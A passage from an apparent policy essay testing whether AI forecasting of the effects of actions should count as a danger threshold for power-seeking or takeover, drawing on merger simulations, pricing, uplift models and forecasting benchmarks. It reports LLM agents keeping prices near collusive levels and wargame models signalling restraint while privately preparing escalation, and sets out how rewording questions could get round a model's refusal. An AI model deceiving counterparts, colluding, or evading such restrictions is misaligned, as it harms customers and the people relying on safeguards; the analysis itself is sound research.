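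This reply is right that a duty to make rough forecasts doesn't show that anyone needs excellent ones, but by its own account the difference is one of quality. CBO already forecasts the reactions of state governments, which have their own interests and don't want to lose the money. A forecast needs to cover this kind of response when people resist. CBO describes its work on states' responses as an area of ongoing analysis and asks legislators for data that would improve it. A state that doesn't know whether to budget for 15% or 40% of the people concerned losing coverage would also like a better forecast. A limit set at today's standard would therefore block improvements that governments have good reason to want.

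The objection is more persuasive about detail than about accuracy. KFF's *How Will the 2025 Reconciliation Law Affect the Uninsured Rate* explains that CBO estimates what share of the affected people live in states that respond in each way. CBO does not try to predict what each state will do. Its estimate is enough for a national budget, but someone trying to defeat a particular governor would need to know what that governor will do.

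## Business planning: how customers and rivals respond

A national budget office can average its forecast over 50 state governments, but a firm often needs to know what one main competitor will do. Suppose a firm makes a product for 6 a unit, sells 1,000 units a month at a price of 10, and is considering cutting the price to 9.

| | Units sold | Profit per unit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays at 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
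| Price of 9, rival holds its price | 1,500 | 3 | 4,500 |
| Price of 9, rival matches | 1,050 | 3 | 3,150 |

The cut gains 500 if the rival does nothing and loses 850 if the rival matches it, so it is worth making only if the chance of a match is below 37%.

To estimate that chance, the firm can compare what the rival would earn by holding its price and by matching the cut. Suppose the rival also sells 1,000 units at 10, and would sell only 600 if it held its price after the cut. If its unit cost is 6, it would earn 2,400 by holding and 3,150 by matching, so it will probably match. If its unit cost is 8, it would earn 1,200 by holding and 1,050 by matching, so it will probably hold. The firm's best decision therefore depends on a cost that the rival keeps secret. It may also depend on how patient the rival is, since a patient rival might accept lower profits for a few months to discourage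 future cuts.

According to the argument for the danger claim, these forecasts are dangerous because they allow planning around people who resist. A shop setting a price also has to plan around such people, on a small scale. Its forecasts aren't always good for the public, though. If each firm expects the other to match any price cut, neither cuts, and customers keep paying 10.

### Testing offers on customers

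Customers' responses are easier to measure than a rival's. In an A/B test, a firm randomly shows each customer one of two versions of a page, price or advertisement and compares what the two groups buy. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) calls these tests the gold standard and says organisations run thousands of them a year. However, a test can require hundreds of thousands or even millions of interactions. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) says live experiments can also be infeasible for decisions such as pricing.

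A price test can also mislead a firm when a rival would respond to a general price cut. If the firm offers a price of 9 to a random tenth of its customers for a week, the rival may not notice. The test would correctly show that sales to this group rise by half, and the firm would expect to earn 4,500 from a general price cut that might bring in 3,150. Random assignment removes confounding among the customers, but a public price cut is a different action from a small, quiet test because the rival is more likely to respond to it.

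An A/B test answers "what if" only for the versions that someone has thought of. Uplift models do the same for individual customers, by predicting how much an offer would change each one's behaviour. *Robust Uplift Modeling with Large-Scale Contexts for Real-time Marketing* (2025) defines the uplift for customer i as

τᵢ = yᵢ(1) − yᵢ(0)

where yᵢ(1) is the customer's response with the offer and yᵢ(0) the response without it. Nobody can observe both, so the model estimates the average difference among customers with similar characteristics. According to *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025), researchers typically design uplift models for data from randomised experiments.

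Suppose a discount raises regular customers' chance of buying from 88% to 90%, and occasional customers' chance from 10% to 30%. If a company uses a model that ranks customers by how likely they are to buy, it will send the discounts to the regulars, and 100 discounts will produce about two extra sales. If it uses an uplift model, which ranks customers by how much the discount raises their chance of buying, it will send them to the occasional customers and produce about 20.

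Firms can check these forecasts better than most governments can. They rank customers by predicted uplift, or how much an offer should increase each customer's purchases, then compare high-ranked customers who happened to get the offer with those who didn't. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) tested four methods on data from the advertising company Criteo. With the best method, the 20% of customers with the highest predicted uplift accounted for 77.7% of the extra sales. In a hypothetical campaign at $1 per contact, a firm with a million customers could get most of the benefit by contacting only that 20%, for $200,000 instead of $1 million. But when the study used another of the methods to measure uncertainty, it classed 98% of the individual estimates as uncertain, so the forecasts were good enough to rank a large group but not to predict how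 an offer would affect a particular person.

An uplift model only estimates how much an offer would change each customer's behavior. A firm that sends the offer to the top 20% adds a very simple search, because it has only two possible actions for each customer.

### Systems that choose their own settings

A firm can often plan its capacity from a plain forecast of demand, as a clinic can plan its nurse staffing. If the firm is also cutting its price, the plan depends on how its rival responds. A factory built to make 1,500 units will have 450 units of idle capacity if the rival matches the cut and sales reach only 1,050. Software for "what if" questions shows the cost of each possible plan, and software that picks the cheapest plan also searches over possible actions.

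*Model Predictive Control for Energy-Efficient Operations of Data Centers* (Ogura, Wan and Kasahara, 2018) describes a method that sets both the number of active servers and the temperature of the cooling air together to minimize energy use. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to predict the results of different sequences of settings. It carries out only the first step of the best sequence, then measures the result and plans again.

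For example, a server room is at 25 degrees and must stay below 27. The computers will add 1 degree in the next half-hour and 6 degrees in the one after. Fans on low remove 1 degree per half-hour, and fans on high remove 3.

| First half-hour | Second half-hour | Temperature after each |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 25, then 30 |
| Low | High | 25, then 28 |
| High | Low | 23, then 28 |
| High | High | 23, then 26 |

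The controller turns the fans to high at once, while the room is still cool. A thermostat that waited for the room to warm up would leave the fans on low until even the high setting was too weak. The workload forecast doesn't need to account for the fans, because they don't affect how hard the computers work. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) combines such a forecast with models of how the equipment heats up. It compares its controller with one that only reacts to measurements, a type it describes as common in practice. So data centres can manage without predictive control, although they may use more energy or run hotter.

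The 2019 survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* describes a controller in a large commercial data centre that learned its model by trying random but safe settings for fans and water flow, in effect running its own randomised experiment.

Such a controller is a planner that forecasts the effects of its own actions. It acts without anyone's approval, but it is harmless because it can change only the cooling. Any rule that treated searching over actions as the sign of danger would have to account for harmless machines like this one.

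### How authorities forecast the effects of a merger

When two competitors want to merge, competition authorities try to protect customers by forecasting whether the merged firm would raise prices and how the remaining rivals would respond. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) notes that antitrust agencies routinely use models of demand to make these forecasts. A merger simulation combines a demand model with a model of how firms set prices.

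Suppose two firms each sell one brand of tea. Both charge 40 and sell 60 boxes, and there are no other brands.

1. The authority estimates demand from past sales. It finds that when one brand raises its price by 1, that brand loses two sales, and one of the two goes to the other brand.
2. It infers the firms' costs by assuming that each firm already charges its most profitable price. At that price, a small further increase gains as much as it loses. Charging 1 more gains 60, and losing two sales costs 2 × (40 − c), where c is the cost per box. The two are equal if c is 10.
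3. It changes the ownership. The merged firm keeps one of every two lost sales, because that customer buys its other brand.
4. It solves for the new prices. If both brands cost p, each sells 100 − p boxes. Charging 1 more for one brand now gains 100 − p and loses only p − 10, so the most profitable price is 55.

The merger would therefore raise prices by 37.5%. When there are other firms in the market, the program repeats the calculation for every firm until none could earn more by changing its price, so the forecast includes the rivals' responses. The program searches for each firm's best price to predict how the firms would behave, and the authority uses the result to answer a "what if" question. A manager at the tea company could use the same program to set prices.

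In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013) describe a merger they simulated for the Swedish competition authority before anyone knew the outcome. GlaxoSmithKline wanted to buy AstraZeneca Tika, and the two were the only firms in Sweden selling paracetamol painkillers without a prescription. The researchers' preferred model, based on monthly sales from 1995 to 2008, predicted that paracetamol prices would rise by 34% if the merger did not reduce costs. Across all the scenarios they gave the authority, the predictions ranged from a 0.1% fall to that 34% rise.

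The authority approved the merger in April 2009. It expected new competition because Sweden was about to end the state's pharmacy monopoly. It also cited the simulation as showing no significant price increase, although the simulation showed this only if the merger cut costs by a quarter. Prices jumped within about a month, and few new competitors appeared. The researchers compared average prices in the two years before and after the merger with their preferred model's prediction.

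| | Predicted price change | Actual price change |
|---|---|---|
| All paracetamol | +34% | +42% |
| AZT's products | +21% | +43% |
| GSK's products | +60% | +46% |
| Rivals' ibuprofen | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Rivals' aspirin | +0.8% | +11% |

The main forecast was good and would have been more useful to the authority than the authority's own optimistic view. The forecast for the aspirin sellers was poor, though part of the error may have arisen because the Swedish medicines agency required smaller packs of both paracetamol and aspirin at about this time. Still, the simulation was clearly better at predicting the average effect of the merger than at predicting what each firm would do.

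One success doesn't show that the method is reliable. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues) compared predicted and actual prices for 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods, and found that the predicted changes were typically larger than the real ones. Simulations were still more effective than structural presumptions, which judge a merger by how concentrated the market is. The sample contains only mergers that went ahead, so the simulations may be less biased than they look if authorities tend to block mergers that would raise prices a lot.

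Much of the error may come from the assumption about how firms compete. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) found that a standard simulation of the merger of American Airlines and US Airways predicted an average price rise of 6.66%, with increases of up to 40% on some routes. A more flexible machine-learning model of firms' pricing came substantially closer to what happened. Better AI forecasts of strategic behaviour could therefore help regulators. *Merger simulations in EU merger control* (Andrews and Ormosi, 2025) reports that the European Commission has been using simulations less since the late 2010s, and that merging firms also submit their own.

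The firms in these simulations choose only their prices and seek only profit, so they are much easier to predict than people resisting a seizure of power. But a limit on forecasting opponents' responses would still affect officials who predict what firms will do with more market power.

### Language models as customers and competitors

Because experiments are slow and past sales cover few prices, researchers have tried using language models in place of customers. Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, used sales records for 100 pairs of trousers from the clothing company H&M. They had GPT-5-mini play 50 types of customer and estimate the chance that each would buy a product at various prices. In one example, GPT-5-mini gave a frequent shopper a 95% chance of buying some jeans at $11.99 and 64% at $19.99. These estimates are far too high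 for most people who see a product online, so the researchers added a type of customer who never buys and used real sales to adjust the probabilities.

They fitted the model on 60 of the products and tested it on the other 40. Its error, a measure of how far the predicted range of sales was from actual sales, was 0.94 with the adjustment to the probabilities and 1.00 without it. A conventional model using the same text and images scored 0.99, so the language model's error was about 5% lower, but only with the adjustment.

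The test also doesn't show how well the model predicts the effect of a price change. H&M chose the prices in the records, perhaps discounting trousers that had stopped selling, so confounding may distort the estimates. The records also omit days on which a product didn't sell at all. The system then searches for the price with the highest expected revenue, and its choices achieved over 90% of the best possible revenue with fewer than three sales records per product. However, Huang and Wang calculated the "best possible" revenue from a version of their own model, so this result shows how quickly the method learns when its assumptions are true.

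Imitating particular people is harder. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the real person in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. A model given only facts such as age, sex and income scored 0.746, one given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.20. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The studies mostly measured attitudes and intentions rather than purchases, but the results suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on twins to predict which customers an offer would persuade.

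High accuracy figures for language models that predict A/B test results can be misleading. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of A/B tests consist mostly of tests in which the new version won. A model that always prefers the new page can therefore be right about 75–85% of the time, even though its predictions don't help anyone decide which page to use.

Simulated customers also make it easy to turn a "what if" tool into a planner. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) describes a program in which simulated shoppers walk around a copy of a real shop. The user can test one price or layout, or have the program search for the best one. Lee both developed the program and ran its validation, so the paper is better evidence of what such tools do than of how accurate they are.

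Language models can stand in for competitors too, but the forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) simulated markets with two firms and measured how far one firm lowered its price after the other did. When the small language model Mistral-7B set the prices, the rival cut its price by only 0.04 for every 1 that the first firm cut. When programs that had learned pricing by trial and error set them, the rival cut its price by 1.30. If these ratios held in the price-cut example, the first kind of rival would charge 9.96 and the second 8.70. A firm that had practised against the language model would make the cut, then regret it if the real rival behaved like the other programs. The simulation doesn't show which kind of rival a human manager resembles.

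In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), markets run entirely by language models ended anywhere from the competitive price to nearly the price a monopolist would charge, depending on details of the set-up such as how the agents saw past prices. Some agents set high prices that led their competitors to keep prices high too. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found that five simulated firms run by GPT-4 also kept prices above the competitive level, and interpreted this as intentional collusion. High prices alone are weak evidence of intention, but customers would pay more whether or not the firms meant to collude.

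Running a whole business is a more demanding test. *Business Arena* (2026) had 15 models run a simulated online shop ten times each, starting with $80,000, and 51% of the runs lost money. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with $188,488 on average, while the best strategy designed by human experts reached $436,195. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites other recent tests in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to respond to competitors. ActTime scored forecasts alone, but Business Arena scores only the final result, so a loss could come from a bad forecast of customer behavior or from never considering a better plan.

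## Whether the ability can be measured apart from general forecasting

A danger threshold needs a test that scores each AI model on how well it forecasts the effects of actions. Such a test is hard to build because a decision maker can take only one action at a time. A shop that cuts its price from 10 to 9 learns how much it sells at 9, but not how much it would have sold that month at 10. If a model forecast sales at both prices, the shop can check only one of the forecasts.

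### Forecasts that nobody can score

The usual score for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is p, a forecaster who answers f scores on average

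p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

so the best answer is the true probability.

When a forecast is about the effect of an action, the same score can favour the wrong answer. In the hypothetical hospital, 25% of the treated patients died, but only 17.5% would die if everyone got the drug. Suppose an evaluator scores forecasts of death under the drug against the outcomes of the patients who got it. A forecaster who answers 25% for every patient scores 0.188 on average, and one who answers 17.5% scores 0.193. Lower scores are better, so the test favours the 25% forecast even though the manager needs the 17.5% figure.

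Forecasters may also try to influence which of their forecasts are scored. Chen, Kash and colleagues study this problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. In a decision market, an idea from Robin Hanson, experts forecast the result of each possible action, the decision maker reads the forecasts and acts, and the forecasts about the actions not taken become void. In the paper's example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

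Suppose the market pays an expert according to how much they improve the Brier score. If the expert honestly raises the forecast for A to 70%, the manager still hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also lowers the forecast for B to 65%, the manager hires A, and the expert earns 0.01 on average for improving the forecast for A. Nobody finds out that the forecast for B was false, because B never does the job.

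Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised the problem. As Chen and colleagues recount, they showed that if the decision maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every expert in such a market. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule can do so only if every action has some chance of being chosen. In their method, the decision maker chooses by a lottery that favours actions with better forecasts, then divides each expert's score by the probability the lottery gave to the chosen action.

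If the lottery gives B a 90% chance and A a 10% chance, the score for A is ten times larger than usual but counts only one time in ten, so an honest expert earns an average of 0.1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.01 on A. Changing the odds does not change this average. An expert who falsely lowers the forecast for B to 65% now loses an average of 0.15² = 0.0225, more than the 0.01 gained on A.

The drawback is that one time in ten the manager hires the worse developer on purpose. Reducing A's chance to 1% makes this rarer, but the score for A must then be multiplied by a hundred. Chen and colleagues show that the market's maximum possible payout grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) looks for a way to drop the lottery by using other forecasters' answers in place of unobserved outcomes. That would be a poor way to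 test an AI model suspected of forecasting better than everyone else, because the other forecasters might be wrong when the model disagrees with them.

A randomised trial is a lottery of this kind, and it also solves the hospital's problem. Firms can cheaply run such trials on their customers. Governments rarely choose a budget or a response to an invasion by lottery, so forecasts about the decisions that matter most to the danger claim are unlikely to be scored this way.

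### Game worlds that run twice

In a simulator, researchers can take both actions. Lee and colleagues did this in ForecastBench-Sim, which uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, collect gold and fight. A language model reads a report on a game at turn 60, with six maps and about 300 lines of tables and events. It then forecasts the game's state at points between turns 90 and 270. The researchers score plain forecasts against what happens in the rest of the game. For action-conditional forecasts, they copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy play on. They tried two changes, turning one civilisation's government into a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

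The "intervention gain" measure compares two forecasts with the outcome in the changed game. The model makes the first forecast before being told about the change and the second afterwards. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that a treasury will exceed some amount, and raises this to 60% when told about the gold. If the treasury does exceed that amount, the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20. If it doesn't, the gain is −0.20.

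Nine models all had positive average gains, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is some evidence that they could predict the changes' effects, but a gain can have other causes. If a model usually underestimates treasuries, its forecasts will improve after any news that makes it raise them, even if the civilisation has spent the extra gold by turn 90. Even a model that forecasts both versions of the game perfectly will gain little if the change has little effect.

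The researchers also checked whether models were merely reacting to the word "if". They gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.169 without any condition. With the real change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. So the model was responding to the content of the condition, but its score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, and the check gives no evidence that its forecasts changed in the right direction. Lee and colleagues call the intervention part of the benchmark a demonstration.

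Their larger set of results covers plain forecasts on 4,655 yes-or-no questions. Generally more capable models tended to do better. Across 31 models, the correlation between models' ranks on these questions and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, was 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.63 for questions only 30 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues didn't calculate this correlation for intervention gain, and nine models would be too few for a reliable answer.

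The opponents in these games follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting such games may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries, the kind that someone seizing power would face.

### Settings that nobody has tried

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task gives a model a history of changes made to between one and five inputs at various times, and of how some quantity, such as the load on a computer, responded. The model then has to forecast the response to one more change. In half of the design this change repeats an earlier one, and in the other half it moves the inputs beyond any values in the history.

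The main measure is a skill score, the percentage by which a model reduces the error of a naive forecast. Here the naive forecast is that the value will stay at its last observed level. If the naive forecast is off by 20 and the model is off by 5, the model's skill is 75%. A negative score means the model did worse than the naive forecast.

| | All tasks | Repeated settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
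| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL (specialised forecasting model) | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost (conventional machine learning) | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every model did much worse on new settings. Models did better on them when they had a longer record of past changes. Claude Opus 4.8's skill rose from 24% with the shortest histories to 58% with the longest.

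Forecasting was especially hard when several inputs changed at once. Claude and Gemini both had a skill of 75% on new settings with one input, but only 19% and 15% with five. A small specialised model called t0-gamma reached 27% with five inputs, and it takes about a twentieth of a second per forecast, while Claude takes more than four minutes. The most capable general models led on average but not on the hardest tasks, which suggests that the ability is at least partly separate from general capability.

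WhatIf-Bench leaves out some of what makes such forecasts difficult elsewhere. Ashok and colleagues chose the changes to the inputs, so there is no confounding, and they list confounded and misleading inputs as future work. Water pipes also don't respond to a forecaster's plans. The skill score partly measures general forecasting, because a model that predicted the daily rhythm of water use but ignored the change in the inputs could still beat the naive forecast.

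### Effects, and the decisions based on them

One way to measure the ability apart from general forecasting is to score only the predicted difference between the outcomes with and without the action. Suppose a greenhouse would be at 20 degrees with the heating left alone and at 24 degrees with it turned up, so turning it up adds 4 degrees. A model that predicts 18 and 22 gets both temperatures wrong but the effect exactly right, so it would score higher than a model that predicts 20 and 21, which gets the first temperature right but predicts only 1 of the 4 degrees added.

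In the ActTime experiments, Zhou and colleagues scored effects this way and also scored decisions. Each forecasting method rated a set of possible plans, and the researchers measured the regret, which is how much worse the chosen plan was than the best one. Roughly, a regret of 0 means that the method picked the best plan, and 1 means that it did no better than picking at random. The table below shows the results for three of the eight methods in the simulated warehouses. Lower figures are better in every column.

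| | Error on the actual course of events | Error on effects | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.221 | 0.654 | 0.117 |
| TFT | 0.099 | 0.308 | 0.159 |
| ActTime | 0.079 | 0.224 | 0.156 |

Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, made errors about effects nearly three times as large as ActTime's but still chose better plans. This can happen because a planner only needs to rank the actions correctly. In the earlier example, the true net values of actions A, B and C were 15, 25 and 20. Forecasts of 50, 90 and 60 are far too high but still lead the planner to choose B, the best action, while forecasts of 15, 22 and 23 are much closer but lead it to choose C.

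Across the four simulators, 28.4% of the pairs of methods changed order between the ranking for effects and the ranking for decisions, compared with 17.8% between the ranking for the actual course of events and the ranking for effects. In the simulated buildings, 41.3% of the pairs changed order between effects and decisions. The correlation between the rankings was 0.51 for effects and decisions, and 0.76 for the actual course of events and effects. The ranking for decisions also depended on how decisions were measured. When the methods had to run the warehouse step by step and revise their plans as they went, ActTime did best and ridge regression did worse than TFT.

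So researchers can measure the forecasting of effects separately, at least in a simulator that can run both futures. The weaker link between forecasting effects and making good decisions fits poorly with the danger claim, which treats these forecasts as the main limit on planning. If the same were true of general AI models, a high score for forecasting effects would be only moderate evidence that a system could plan well. But all eight methods were specialised forecasting programs, so it isn't clear how far the result extends.

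### Predicting people

The danger claim is mainly about people's responses. Researchers can score forecasts of these responses without a simulator by running randomised experiments, which try both actions at once on different people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data.

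This was an early sign that language models could forecast some effects on people well. But the correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right, since doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. The experiments also measured only survey answers, from people who had no reason to resist. Language models did much worse in the later study of "digital twins", where they had to imitate particular people. Predicting an average effect seems much easier than predicting one person's response, which is what someone trying to outmanoeuvre a particular opponent needs to do.

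*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) centres on forecasts about opponents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The models sometimes signalled restraint while preparing to escalate, and they reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. Payne sees this as sophisticated strategic behaviour.

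The games are weaker evidence about forecasting the effects of one's own actions. Both sides moved at the same time, so a model's action could affect the opponent's actions only on later turns. The forecast was therefore closer to an ordinary forecast of what the opponent would do anyway. The opponents were also language models, and people might respond differently.

Winning also doesn't show which model forecast best. Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, including all of those without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. If winning were a good measure of general skill at forecasting opponents, a deadline shouldn't reverse the two models' order so sharply. The results may have depended more on each model's willingness to escalate.

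A foreign policy benchmark may measure only how willing a model is to recommend certain actions. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives models 400 scenarios and records which option they recommend. In two-option scenarios about escalation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a small Llama model about 45%. These figures can help an official decide whether to trust a model's advice, but the benchmark doesn't test whether either model could predict what force would achieve.

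### Plain forecasts as a stand-in

Evaluators have far more data on plain forecasts. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench draws some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best language models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress at the recent rate. In July, the institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation.

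Results from Metaculus, a forecasting website, are similar. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

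AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans, but they may be worse at forecasting the effects of actions, which is the supposedly dangerous ability. Plain forecasting may therefore be a poor stand-in for it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, about a year before the article, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand them. The experts interviewed thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but expected gradual improvement as models became more capable. This is a second-hand account of an older test, and the institute is preparing a new one. The result is consistent with a similar gap that CivWorldBench found in a strategy game.

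Conditional questions may also fail to measure how well someone forecasts the effects of an action. Astral Codex Ten points out that someone who asks whether the economy will suffer if the Democrats win an election usually wants to know what their victory would cause. But voters may turn to a party because the economy is already weakening. If evaluators score the forecasts only when the party wins, they reward accurate estimates of how likely a weak economy is given a win, P(Y | X), whether or not the win caused it. The hospital test had the same problem.

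The evidence so far suggests that models' ability to forecast the effects of actions improves with general capability, but less regularly than plain forecasting does. If this ability closely tracks general capability, a danger threshold for it would flag mostly the same models as a general capability threshold. It would therefore give a regulator little extra information, and it would apply to each new generation of models that hospitals and ministries want to use. If the ability doesn't track general capability closely, an evaluator needs a separate test rather than the plain-forecast score that TakeOverBench uses.

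An evaluator using a separate test would still face difficult choices about how to run it. On WhatIf-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2% with a medium amount of reasoning and 70.0% with a high amount, so it would exceed a 65% threshold only with the high amount. The choice of tasks matters even more, since Claude Opus 4.8's skill on new settings ranged from 75% with one input to 19% with five. A regulator worried about power-seeking would also want opponents who adapt. Neither Freeciv, whose civilisations follow fixed rules, nor WhatIf-Bench, whose tasks involve pipes and servers, provides them.

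## Lines drawn by what the forecast is about

Even if doctors, governments and firms all need action-conditional forecasts, a supporter of the danger claim could try to separate the dangerous ones by subject. A developer could then make its model refuse certain kinds of question, or an evaluator could base a danger threshold on those kinds alone. Six decisions can test such a line:

1. A doctor chooses a drug for a patient.
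2. A government decides whether to raise the minimum wage.
3. A firm considers cutting its price against a rival.
4. A health agency tests which messages lead more people to get vaccinated.
5. A campaign covertly deceives voters.
6. A group plans an unlawful seizure of power.

A good line would cover the last two but not the first four. The table shows what each of five candidate lines would cover. A time horizon counts as long if it is over a year.

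| | Any action-conditional question | Effects on people | Opponents who would resist | Long time horizon | Deception or coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a drug | Covered | Depends | Not covered | Depends | Not covered |
| Raising the minimum wage | Covered | Covered | Depends | Covered | Depends |
| Cutting a price | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Testing vaccination messages | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
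| Deceiving voters | Covered | Covered | Depends | Not covered | Covered |
| Seizing power | Covered | Covered | Covered | Depends | Covered |

The deception line comes closest to sorting the six correctly. It restricts the action X in the expression P(Y | do(X)), while the lines about people, opponents and time restrict the outcome Y.

### Banning the form of the question

Restricting every action-conditional question would affect all six decisions without distinguishing between them. The doctor would have to go back to ordinary risk scores, and the government to past records, which can mislead when people respond to a new rule, as Lucas argued. The restriction can also miss dangerous uses, because a group that has already settled on a plan may need only an ordinary forecast of when the government will be weakest.

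A defender of the threshold could answer that it triggers scrutiny rather than a ban, and that legitimate users could get exemptions. Only the rule for granting exemptions would then distinguish the doctor from the plotters.

A ban on the form of a question is also easy to get around by rewording. If a model refuses to forecast the effects of the user's own actions, a firm can ask what would happen if another firm with the same costs, customers and rival cut its price. P(Y | do(X)) doesn't specify who acts, so the answer is the same. Extending the ban to everyone's actions would prevent this, but it would also stop a competition authority from asking how a merger would affect prices.

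Another way is to ask for two plain forecasts and divide one by the other:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

In the hypothetical hospital, 500 of the 1,000 patients get the drug, and 125 of those 500 die. The two plain forecasts are therefore 50% for getting the drug and 12.5% for getting it and dying. Dividing the second by the first gives 25%, which is P(Y | X), the death rate among patients who get the drug. If everyone got the drug, the death rate would be 17.5%. The 25% is higher because both plain forecasts, and therefore their ratio, assume that doctors go on giving the drug mostly to severe cases.

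The same problem would affect a forecast about seizing power. If groups mostly try it when a government is already weak, the success rate among attempts will be higher than the chance of success for a group that tries at another time. The division is also sensitive to small errors when the action is rare. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2% chance that some action will happen and a 0.1% chance that it will happen and succeed. The ratio is 50%, but an error of 0.05 percentage points in the second figure would change it to 25% or 75%.

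A user who knows the confounder can do better using only plain forecasts. In the hospital, 40% of all patients are severe and get the drug, and 12% are severe, get the drug and die, so the death rate among severe patients who get the drug is 30%. For mild patients the figures are 10% and 0.5%, which gives 5%. The user can weight the two rates by each group's share of all patients, as analysts do with medical records, and get the right answer of 17.5%. This method fails if the user has missed a confounder.

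A single question can have the same effect if the user asks how likely a patient is to die, given that a coin toss assigned the patient to the drug. This is formally an observational conditional forecast. But nothing that affects the patient's health also affects the coin, so the right answer equals P(Y | do(X)), provided the model takes the coin toss into account.

A developer could try to stop all this by having the model judge what the user is trying to find out, however the question is worded. That might work, but a model that can recognise a dangerous purpose could refuse for that reason and still answer the doctor.

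### Effects on people

The argument for drawing the line at forecasts of effects on people is that the kind of power Carlsmith worries about is power over people. Predicting how much weight a bridge can bear, for example, doesn't give anyone control over others.

Whether this line covers medicine depends on what counts as an effect on a person. A drug acts on a patient's body, so a literal reading covers almost every treatment. A defender could narrow the line to effects on what people believe or decide, but doctors need some of those forecasts too. Suppose drug A works for 80% of the patients who keep taking it, but half stop because of side effects. Drug B works for only 60% of those who keep taking it, but 90% do. If neither drug helps those who stop, A helps 40% of all patients and B helps 54%, so a doctor who ignored patients' behaviour would wrongly choose A.

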